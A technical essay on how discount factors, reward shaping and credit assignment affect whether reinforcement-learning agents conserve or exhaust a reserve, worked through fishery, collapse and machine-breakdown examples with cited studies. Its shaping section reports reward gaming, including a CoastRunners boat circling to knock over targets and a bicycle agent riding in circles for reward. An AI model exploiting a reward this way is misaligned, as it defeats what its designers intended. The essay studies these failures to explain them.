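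- Some species die out below a minimum population. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that extinction is then optimal from a small enough stock at any discount rate. In such a case, raising γ cannot save the reserve.

Sinn notes that harvesting costs also protect a species less when it needs a minimum population to survive. If fishing is still profitable when the population falls below that minimum, the species can die out even though catching the last few fish would have been prohibitively expensive.

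A discount rate that falls with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, can also lead a planner to exhaust a stock through preference reversal. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* examines a planner who fishes heavily in the early years, when the rate is high, and intends to let the stock recover later, when the rate will be lower. This plan can be optimal if the planner keeps to it, but a planner who repeatedly recalculates will start each new plan with heavy fishing. The stock can then fall so low that the optimal policy is to exhaust it.

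Munro and Sumaila offer two reasons why a public manager might conserve a stock that a private owner would exhaust. Society's discount rate is probably lower than a private owner's, and society may value a species' existence apart from its catch. Adding that existence value to the objective can prevent depletion even if fishing costs never rise. A large enough reserve penalty has much the same effect on a trained agent.

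### The collapse example

In the fishery example, the agent knows exactly how much stock each harvest will leave. Other reserves fail suddenly and unpredictably, and a high discount factor may not be enough to make the agent careful with them. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest case, in which the environment is either prosperous or degraded and the agent puts low or high pressure on it at each step.

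| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | Low pressure | Stays prosperous | r_l |
| Prosperous | High pressure | Stays prosperous with probability 1−δ | r_h |
| | | Collapses with probability δ | 0 |
| Degraded | Low pressure | Recovers with probability ρ, otherwise stays degraded | 0 |
| Degraded | High pressure | Stays degraded | 0 |

From here on, δ is the probability of collapse, as in the paper, rather than a discount rate. High pressure normally yields a higher reward than low pressure, so r_h > r_l. Barfuss and colleagues focus on two policies. The *risky policy* applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure while it is degraded. The *cautious policy* always applies low pressure. The two remaining policies apply high pressure in the degraded state, which traps the agent there without reward.

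The paper multiplies returns by 1−γ, so that a constant reward of r per step has a value of r at any discount factor. On this scale, the cautious policy is worth r_l from the prosperous state. For the risky policy, let P be the value from the prosperous state and D the value from the degraded state. The Bellman equation gives

P = (1−δ) · [ (1−γ) · r_h + γP ] + δγD

D = (1−ρ) · γD + ργP

The second equation gives D = γρP / (1−γ+γρ). Substituting this into the first and multiplying through by 1−γ+γρ leaves

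P · (1−γ) · [ 1−γ+γ(ρ+δ) ] = (1−δ)(1−γ)(1−γ+γρ) · r_h

and therefore

P = r_h · (1−δ)(1−γ+γρ) / (1−γ+γ(ρ+δ))

This matches the expression in the paper's Methods, which writes the denominator as 1 − (1−δ−ρ)γ.

With δ = 0.05, a prosperous environment under high pressure lasts about 20 steps on average, and with ρ = 0.01, a degraded one takes about 100 to recover. If the safe reward is half r_h, caution is worth 0.5 r_h at any γ, while the risky policy is worth 0.67 r_h at γ = 0.9 and 0.27 r_h at γ = 0.99. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.956, and caution is optimal above that. An agent with γ = 0.95 would therefore choose the risky policy and, in the long run, spend five sixths of its time in the degraded state.

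### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

Barfuss and colleagues compare three standards for judging a policy. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any state. It is *sustainable* if every state the agent eventually visits has a value of at least r_min, a minimum the designer chooses. It is *safe* if the agent eventually visits only the prosperous state. The cautious policy is always safe, and is sustainable if r_l is at least r_min. The risky policy is never safe, and is sustainable only if the degraded state also has a value of at least r_min.

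With the numbers above, γ = 0.9 and r_min = 0.3 r_h, the degraded state is worth only about 0.06 r_h under the risky policy, so the policy is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. With faster recovery (ρ = 0.2), the risky policy is optimal at every γ and also sustainable above γ ≈ 0.72. A more patient agent gives more weight to the rewards that follow recovery, so it values the degraded state more highly. This makes the collapse acceptable, although it is still just as likely.

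The optimal and safe policies still conflict without discounting. At γ = 1, the formula becomes r_h(1−δ)ρ/(ρ+δ), the average reward per step over the long run. For δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2 it is 0.76 r_h, well above the 0.5 r_h that the cautious policy earns, although the environment is degraded a fifth of the time. Raising γ makes the agent less willing to take risks. With ρ = 0.2, the risky policy is optimal for collapse probabilities δ up to 0.5 at γ = 0 but only up to 0.14 at γ = 1, so no discount factor produces caution when δ is below 0.14.

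Part of this result comes from the strict definition of safety, which Barfuss and colleagues describe as an extreme position. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse per step counts as unsafe, just like one that collapses every other step. Even under a looser definition, an agent that accepts occasional collapses is doing what the designer wants if the intended objective is average reward. A designer who also wants the reserve to stay intact has to include that requirement in the objective separately. Barfuss and colleagues suggest constrained optimisation, which means choosing the highest-value policy among those that are safe and sustainable.

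When δ, ρ, γ and the two reward ratios each range from 0 to 1, the three standards agree on whether a given policy is acceptable in about 45% of the parameter space. Where they disagree, most often a risky policy is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These results do not estimate how often real systems have this problem, since half of the space has a collapse probability above 0.5 per step.

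### Climate, fisheries and farming

Barfuss and colleagues then apply the model to three real systems, with each step representing one year. If a state lasts N years on average, the yearly probability of leaving it is 1/(N+1). They treat the climate as likely to collapse within a few decades under business as usual and almost unable to recover afterwards. For fisheries, they assume about 20 years to collapse, based on high cod stocks in the Baltic Sea from about 1970 to 1990, and 50 years to recover. For farmland, they assume 100 years to collapse, as in the wheatbelt of Western Australia, and 300 to recover.

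The formula for P gives how patient an agent must be in each case. The table again assumes that caution earns half the reward of high pressure and that the climate never recovers.

| System | Average years to collapse | Average years to recover | Caution is optimal above γ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, faster collapse | 20 | never | 0.950 |
| Climate, slower collapse | 50 | never | 0.980 |
| Fisheries | 20 | 50 | 0.968 |
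| Farmland | 100 | 300 | 0.993 |

Barfuss and colleagues considered yearly discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 and also varied the rewards. For the climate, they found that all three standards probably favour caution if collapse takes about 20 years or less. If it takes 50 years or more, the risky policy is likely to be optimal, but it is neither sustainable nor safe. Their result for fisheries is unclear, and the threshold of 0.968 lies near the middle of their range of discount factors. For farmland, they found that the risky policy is very likely to be optimal. They call the exercise qualitative and say that representing the whole climate as one system with two states is "a huge simplification".

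In the climate rows, if collapse is permanent and caution yields half as much reward, caution is optimal only when the agent's effective horizon exceeds the average time to collapse. That horizon is 20 years at γ = 0.95 and 50 years at γ = 0.98. A slower collapse therefore requires a more patient agent, even though it leaves more time to act. If caution yields 70% as much reward, the horizon needs to be only about three sevenths of the time to collapse. The possibility of recovery raises the required horizon because it makes collapse less harmful. In the farmland case, the effective horizon has to be about 149 years, or about 1.5 times the average time to collapse.

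## How dense rewards and shaping change what the agent conserves

In the collapse example, high pressure earns a reward at almost every step, while the collapse comes later. Many actions that use up a reserve likewise bring small, frequent rewards and then a large loss. The small rewards may be real income, or a designer may have added them so that the agent learns faster. Either way, they can add up to more than the discounted loss.

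### A bonus of 1 per step against a cost of 150

Suppose an agent can run a machine without maintenance. It earns a bonus of 1 at each of the next 100 steps, and then the machine breaks down at a cost of 150. The agent cannot stop once it has started, and it earns nothing if it refrains. Without discounting, running the machine loses 50, so the agent should refrain. At γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth

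(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 63.4

and the cost counts as

150 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54.9

so the agent runs the machine for a discounted gain of 8.5. Removing the bonus, the discounting or both shows how much each contributes to the return from running the machine:

| | No bonus | Bonus of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting (γ = 1) | −150 | −50 |
| γ = 0.99 | −54.9 | +8.5 |

The agent proceeds only if the return rises by more than 150, which happens only in the last case, where the bonus and discounting are combined. The bonus alone raises the return by 100, and discounting alone raises it by about 95. Together they raise it by 158.5, less than the sum of the two, because discounting also reduces the bonuses by about 37.

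The bonuses have an advantage because they come early, not because they are frequent. If the agent received all 100 units at the moment of the breakdown, the bonus and the cost would be discounted equally, and the agent would refrain at any γ above zero. If it received all 100 units at the start, it would proceed over a wider range of γ than with the spread-out bonus, refraining only above about 0.996 instead of about 0.9925.

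At γ = 0.99, the agent runs the machine for any bonus above 0.87 per step, although only a bonus above 1.5 would cover the undiscounted cost. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.0004 is enough. The length of the run also matters. If the cost is always one and a half times the total bonus, an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts only runs longer than 75 steps.

The designer loses 50 per breakdown if the bonus is real income, and the full 150 if it was only a training aid. The result also depends on the long lead time, because an agent that could stop just before the last bonus and avoid the breakdown would do so at any γ above 0.007.

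### The bicycle and the boat race

Added rewards can also mislead an agent even without discounting. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of radius 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It could collect rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lose nothing on the rest.

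Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that enters the goal.

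A longer horizon makes this problem worse. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 49 to an agent next to the goal, so it prefers the reward of 100 for finishing. Above γ ≈ 0.995, going back and forth is worth more than 100, and the agent never finishes. In the machine example, by contrast, raising γ above 0.9925 corrected the agent's choice. A designer therefore can't assume that a higher γ will make up for a badly chosen bonus.

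*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own score, with no added bonus. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

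### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

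F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under this *potential-based shaping*, the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. In Klassen's example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, as it was before shaping.

To prove the theorem, add up the extra rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

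[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After N steps, only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where sₙ is the state after the last of the N steps

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, so the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so shaping changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount. As Klassen points out, this holds for all policies, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

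Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term changes the best policy in at least some environments, though it may be harmless in the designer's own. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, the only other safe change to the reward is to multiply all rewards by a positive constant.

Potential-based shaping also keeps a policy that drains a reserve optimal if it was optimal before shaping. In the fishery example at γ = 0.95, taking every fish returns 1 and keeping half the stock returns 0.7375. Suppose the designer tries to encourage conservation by using the stock itself as the potential, Φ(x) = x. Starting from a full stock, both returns fall by 1, to 0 and −0.2625, so taking every fish is still better by 0.2625. A reserve penalty meant to change the optimal policy therefore can't be potential-based.

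Leaving γ out of the formula would make a large difference here. The extra reward would be the change in the stock, x′ − x, and each step's total reward would be the harvest plus that change. This total equals the growth of the fish left in the water, f(s) − s, which is largest at s = 0.5. Starting from a full stock, the optimal agent would therefore keep the fishery at its largest sustainable catch at any γ below 1. The omission works so well here because a fish in the water adds 1 to the potential, the same as the reward for a fish caught. In other tasks, a designer who left out γ could unintentionally change the best policy.

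If shaping with potentials doesn't change the best policy, its purpose is to help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent without shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as one with shaping, if it starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. Ng and colleagues reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time. In one of their test grids, each move went the intended way with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

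### A correction for tasks that end

Many agents train in *episodes*, runs that stop at a goal or after a fixed number of steps. The term γᴺΦ(sₙ) then does not vanish, and it can differ between policies because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ. It chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

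Grześ corrects this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it off. The two final states are then worth 0 and 100, and the agent chooses correctly. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ also shows that removing the extra reward from the last step, as proposed earlier, isn't enough, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials.

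Grześ's correction preserves the best policy for the episode, which may not be the policy the designer wants afterwards. If the fishery example stops after 100 steps, fish left in the water at the end earn nothing, so the optimal agent takes them all on the last step. Potential-based shaping with the correction preserves that last harvest. If the designer leaves Φ(x) = x in place for the final stock, the remaining fish have value beyond the end of the episode, and an agent with γ = 0.99 leaves 0.40 in the water, just as it would if the task never ended.

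### Dense rewards that carry the long-run value

A dense reward does not have to make an agent's choices short-sighted, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can act well if the reward at each step includes the action's long-term gains and losses. Pitis's formula for moving future losses into the immediate reward relies on the same idea.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a training method. They start with a *heuristic* h, a guess at the optimal value function, and train the agent with a discount factor γ′ lower than the task's own γ. To replace the future value that the lower discount factor removes, they change the reward to

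r + (γ − γ′) · h(s′)

If h is the true optimal value function V, the agent finds the optimal policy at any γ′. The new reward weights the next state's value by γ − γ′, and the shorter horizon weights it by γ′. These weights add up to γ, so the Bellman equation is unchanged. With this reward, even an agent with γ′ = 0 would replace the worn machine in Rawat's example.

In the fishery example, the rough heuristic h(x) = x is enough to make the agent conserve fish. Suppose the task's γ is 0.99 but the agent trains with 0.95, which would normally lead it to take every fish. The heuristic adds a reward of 0.04 per unit of fish in the next step's stock. Leaving one more unit behind is then worth (0.95 + 0.04) · f′(s), so the agent leaves 0.40 in the water, the best amount at γ = 0.99. It does this even though, once the stock has settled, it gets more reward per step from this dense term (about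 0.0165) than from the catch (0.0120).

The heuristic h(x) = x is also the value function of a policy that catches every fish immediately. It works because only differences between states matter, and when x is above 0.40, the optimal value also rises by 1 for each unit of fish. A short-sighted policy's values aren't always so useful. Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten positions in a row, where a small reward lies just to the left of the starting position and the best policy goes right, taking a loss of 0.2 on the way. When they halved the discount factor and used a short-sighted policy's values as the heuristic, the agent did not learn the best policy. A policy that moved at random earned less from the starting position than the short-sighted one, but its values worked as a heuristic because they rose and fell along the row much as the optimal values did.

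A poor heuristic can be costly when the horizon is much shorter than the task requires. Cheng and colleagues prove that if h differs from V by at most ε in every state, apart from a constant, the policy that is optimal for the new reward loses at most

ε · ((1 − γ′) / (1 − γ))²

in return. For a task with γ = 0.99, this limit is 25ε when the agent trains with γ′ = 0.95 and 10,000ε when it trains with γ′ = 0. These are worst cases, but they show why Cheng and colleagues raise γ′ back to γ during training. The agent relies on the heuristic at first and less as it gains experience.

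The experiments used simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. In a reaching task that gave −1 at every step away from the goal, a heuristic based on distance let the agent reach the best performance much faster than the standard algorithm did. In four tasks with dense rewards, the heuristic was estimated from data that earlier agents had collected. Learning was again faster, though the gain was small in one task and the agent may have settled on a worse policy in another. None of the tasks tested how well an agent managed a reserve. The main difficulty in such a task would be getting a heuristic that reflects what happens after the reserve runs out, since data from short runs may not include any shortages.

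### How experts write dense rewards

Designers rarely know the long-run value of each state, and many adjust rewards until the agent seems to behave well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty.

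The agent in this task moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous one, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Not being thirsty works like a reserve, because the agent needs it to eat and must leave the food to restore it.

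Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise matched the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each final reward with the participant's own γ, so poor learning could not affect the result. They counted a reward as valid if this policy scored as well as the best policy for the original task, wherever the food and water were. By this test, 53% of the rewards were invalid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

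One participant set the reward to −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. The optimal policy was to drink forever, because leaving the water to eat earns less than staying. If the food is nine steps from the water, a successful trip earns 0.3 per step on the way there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the way back. That is a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or roughly 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water. Many trips would earn even less, because the agent would become thirsty before reaching the food. A dense reward can therefore lead an agent to keep its reserve full and never use it, as well as to deplete it.

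Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people chose the reward values. Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each was to be in and set the rewards accordingly, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate over time. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so a small positive reward for that state looks reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the agent collects it 200 times.

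Many participants also fitted their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by score at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). One reward scored about 94,000 on average at γ = 0.8 but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. These scores accumulated during training, so a low one may mean slow learning rather than a bad optimal policy. A designer who raises γ to protect a reserve should still retest the shaping terms.

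The study covered one small grid, and participants had only an hour. More time might have reduced the errors, but real tasks have more states and reward terms, and designers can rarely compute the optimal policy as a check.

### Comparing reward formulations

Dense rewards would be easier to justify if they reliably improved learning. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine training schemes on problems from a 2023 planning competition, using the same learning algorithm and network for each. The agent had to satisfy as many sub-goals as possible with the shortest plan that did so.

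Discounting and per-step penalties, two common ways of encouraging short plans, can reverse this order of priorities. For example, one plan might satisfy ten sub-goals in 200 steps and another three in 10 steps, with each earning one point per sub-goal at the end. At γ = 0.99, the longer plan is worth 1.3 and the shorter one 2.7. With no discounting but a penalty of 0.05 per step, the longer plan is worth 0 and the shorter one 2.5. In both cases, the agent gives up the larger, later result.

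Agents trained with a sparse reward, given only at the end, solved 40.4% of the problems on average across nine types of task. Those trained with a dense reward for each gain or loss of a sub-goal solved 39.5%. Without discounting, the gains and losses add up to the final number of sub-goals minus the starting number, so the two rewards rank complete plans identically. Subtracting a constant at each step lowered the results slightly, to 39.1% and 38.6%. Potential-based shaping had the highest average, 41.6%, but often produced much longer plans. A method that learns from comparisons between pairs of plans had the lowest result, 23.5%, which Shuhailo and colleagues attribute mainly to too few examples. They ran each method three times and caution that the results may not extend to other algorithms or kinds of problem.

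The evidence from robot control is also mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a standard algorithm performed worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which such algorithms are sensitive. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms. Doubling a potential can affect how easily the agent learns the optimal policy, but it can't change which policy is optimal, whereas doubling an ordinary bonus can.

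## How learning algorithms lose late costs that the objective still counts

An agent can drain a reserve that its training objective favours conserving, because its value estimate for an action may never reflect the late cost of that action. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) separates this credit assignment problem from discounting. An agent can give weight to distant outcomes and still not connect them with its own actions.

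### How a late cost reaches an early action

Most algorithms *bootstrap*, which means that they correct one estimate with the help of another. After each step, one-step bootstrapping moves the estimated value of the current state a fraction α of the way towards

r + γV(s′)

Suppose an agent passes through 100 states in a row, all with estimated values of 0, and then loses 1,000. In the first episode, only the last state's estimate changes, because every earlier state led to one whose estimate was still 0. Each later episode carries the loss back at most one more state, so it takes at least 100 episodes to reach the first state. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first state's estimate gets halfway to its correct value only after about 1,000 episodes.

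A *multi-step return* uses n real rewards before it turns to an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The loss then moves back n states per episode, so with n = 10 it can reach the first state in 10 episodes. If n covers the whole episode, one episode is enough, but the target then includes the effects of every chance event along the way.

*Generalised advantage estimation* blends all these lengths. Many algorithms use it, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly. At each step, the algorithm calculates how far the outcome differed from its expectation:

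δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then credits the action at step t with this surprise and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95. If the value function has not yet learned to predict a loss, the whole loss appears as prediction error when it arrives. The algorithm then weights the loss by (γλ)ᵏ when crediting an action k steps earlier, while the objective weights it by γᵏ.

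| Steps between action and loss | Weight in the objective, γ = 0.99 | Weight in the learning signal, γ = 0.99 | Weight in the objective, γ = 0.999 | Weight in the learning signal, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Raising γ to 0.999 makes the objective count almost all of a loss 100 steps away, but the first learning signal is still only about half a percent of that loss. The extra decay from λ can fade as the value function learns. Once the value function predicts the loss from earlier states, the prediction error occurs at the action that makes the loss likely, and that action gets the full signal. λ would not bias the result if the value function were exact, so it matters when the value function stays wrong.

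*Eligibility traces*, an older method, keep a fading record of recent states or actions and spread each prediction error across them. Meinert and colleagues note that these traces need little computation and work without episodes, but have the same limit because λ and γ together set how fast the record fades.

### Episodes that end before the cost arrives

In the fishery example, the unsustainable catch of 0.0126 takes about 1,300 steps to empty a full stock. If training episodes always start with a full stock and stop after 1,000 steps, the stock is still at about 0.46 at the end, so the agent's training data include the catch but not the collapse.

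An algorithm that treats the time limit as the end of the task gives the last state a future value of 0, so it ignores any costs that come later. The usual remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state, as if the task continued. This corrects the target, but the estimate must be learned from data, and the value function has no data about a nearly empty stock if no episode has reached one. Starting some episodes with a low stock would provide that data.

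Resets can also hide costs. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset may refill a resource or move the agent out of a bad state, which breaks the link between earlier actions and what follows. If the agent has no information about the reset, an exhausted resource seems to reappear on its own.

They propose a test world without resets, where an agent moves around a grid eating coloured beans. It has two reserves, satiety and hydration, which both start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. A salty bean adds 10 to satiety at once and takes 10 from hydration ten steps later. A hydration bean cancels that loss, and the agent can carry one bean, so eating salt makes sense if the agent has prepared. Low reserves carry no penalty until they fall below zero, after which the agent loses reward at every step in proportion to the shortfall. The agent also earns a reward of up to 1 per step for standing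 in a moving band of light.

The ten-step delay is short, and Meinert and colleagues say it does not by itself test long-range credit assignment, but the penalty comes much later. If an agent eats a salty bean at step 200 and never replaces the water, its hydration drops below zero at step 900 instead of step 1,000. The first penalty caused by the bean comes 700 steps after the agent eats it, with a weight of 0.0009 at γ = 0.99 and 0.50 at γ = 0.999. Meinert and colleagues have released a version for human players but have not yet compared any trained agents on it.

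### Why a longer horizon is harder to learn with

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes discounting as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. A lower γ gives later rewards less weight in the return, so they add less noise. If rewards vary independently and have the same variance, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²) times that of a single reward, which is about 5 times at γ = 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999.

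Whether this extra noise is worth accepting depends on how delayed the cost is. If an agent learns from complete returns, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the variance tenfold. A cost 10 steps away gets only a tenth more weight, so the agent needs about eight times as much data to detect it. But a cost 500 steps away gets 92 times as much weight, so the agent needs several hundred times less data. A longer horizon therefore makes very late costs detectable but slows learning about most of what the agent does.

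*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* shows that two common algorithms can respond very differently to the discount factor γ. The agents had to adjust a genetic algorithm's population size as it ran to make it finish quickly. One agent used a form of deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate action values, and the other used PPO. On the largest of the four problem sizes compared, the best deep Q-learning policies had an average running time per problem bit of 8.6 at γ = 0.99 and 6.0 at γ = 1. PPO stayed at about 8.5 with either γ. A policy from mathematical theory took 6.3.

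The variance of the returns is a likely reason, because PPO updates its policy directly from sampled returns. The variance stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 whatever the length of the run, but grew steeply with length at γ = 1. Lowering λ, which should have reduced the noise, did not help. An automatic search over PPO's settings ended with γ = 0.986 and λ = 0.705, which made training steadier but did not produce better policies for the larger problems.

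### Rewards that hide a distant cause

Noise from unrelated rewards can also obscure a late consequence. Hung and colleagues built tasks with three phases to study this. In one, the agent first explores a two-room maze, where it can find a coloured square but earns nothing for doing so. It then spends 30 seconds, or 450 steps, collecting apples for reward. Finally, it earns 10 points if it picks the square of the same colour from a row of four. Any benefit from searching the maze comes only in this last phase.

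For γ = 1, they derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the updates that teach the agent what to do in the first phase:

signal-to-noise ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[apple rewards] · C + Var[Δθ without apples] )

Here Δθ is the update to the policy's parameters, and C does not depend on the rewards. The ratio depends on the apple rewards only through their variance, so large but perfectly steady rewards would not lower it. When the variance is large, doubling it halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as much data to compensate.

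The experiments agree with the formula. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned to search for the square. When a random number of apples gave 1 point each, agents with γ = 0.998 still began to learn, but more slowly. Increasing the variance of the apple reward further while keeping its average fixed eventually stopped them from learning. At γ = 0.998, the final reward still has a weight of about 0.41 at the start of the apple phase, so the objective counted it throughout.

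In the main version of the task, the apple rewards had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. An agent would need about 50 episodes of each of two behaviors in the maze to detect a 10-point difference between them at two standard errors. A trading agent with fluctuating daily income would have the same difficulty noticing what a smaller cash reserve costs it months later.

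Memory alone does not solve the problem. In an easier version of the task, the agent saw the coloured square without having to look for it. The apple phase lasted just as long, but an agent with a suitable memory solved this version at γ = 0.96 because the only choice it had to learn came shortly before the reward. Meinert and colleagues cite similar evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, improve long-term memory but not long-range credit assignment.

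Several methods carry credit across the gap directly:

- *Temporal Value Transport*, the method that Hung and colleagues introduce, records which earlier moments the agent recalls when it predicts a later reward, and passes value back to them. They report that it solves tasks that defeat standard algorithms, and acknowledge that parts of it are heuristic.
- *RUDDER* trains a network to predict an episode's final return from the part seen so far. It then pays the agent whenever the prediction changes. If skipping a repair makes a breakdown likely, the charge comes when the agent skips it.
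- *Hindsight credit assignment* estimates how strongly an outcome depended on each earlier action.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods in episodic tasks. Meinert and colleagues point out that in an endless task, nothing marks when an outcome is complete or how far back its credit should go. An agent that manages a reserve indefinitely would have to infer both.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

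Refilling a reserve usually brings no reward. A robot earns nothing for reaching its charger and benefits only from the work it can do afterwards. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies such unrewarded but necessary steps in a grid game where a team must reach an exit. Laser beams block the way, and an agent can stop a beam of its own colour so that others can pass. The team earns rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but nothing for getting past a laser.

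Two methods designed to discover useful intermediate goals did no better on this game than a standard team algorithm. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both methods can find an intermediate goal only if it carries some reward. When the crossings carried a reward, both methods completed the task.

They then rewarded the team for each agent's first crossing of each laser, using potential-based shaping to keep the best policy unchanged. This made learning much faster. Delaying the reward by one to four steps made the learned policy worse, and longer delays did more damage, although the number of rewards was the same. These results are averages over 30 runs in a small map. A four-step delay barely changes a reward's weight at ordinary discount factors, so discounting cannot explain much of the effect. A reward for topping up a reserve should therefore come as soon as possible after the agent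 tops it up.

### Learning with several horizons at once

If no single γ suits both near and distant consequences, an agent can learn with several. The agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* keeps ten tables of action values, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. A small network sets each table's weight in each state, and it learns those weights by reducing the errors in an undiscounted forecast.

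The agent faced three grid tasks in turn, each for about 4,000 episodes. In separate tests of one γ at a time, the best horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting 40 scattered items, anything from about 32 to 512 steps for reaching a distant goal, and about 128 steps for a task that combined a large, disappearing prize with small local rewards. Every task was scored on the undiscounted total, yet γ = 1 was never among the best settings.

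The combined agent scored between 36 and 40 points in every run, out of about 40 possible. In the third task it always reached the prize, worth 36 points, but often missed some of the small rewards, and in five of the ten runs it gave most weight to horizons that did poorly on their own. The researchers also helped the agent by choosing a learning rate for each task and restarting exploration whenever the task changed.

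Missing information may be a simpler explanation than noise for the preference for short horizons. The agent observed only its position and direction, not which items it had already collected. Long-range forecasts are bound to be poor if the state omits which items remain. An agent that could not observe its reserve would have the same problem, and adding more discount factors would not fix it.

### Average-reward learning and reward centring

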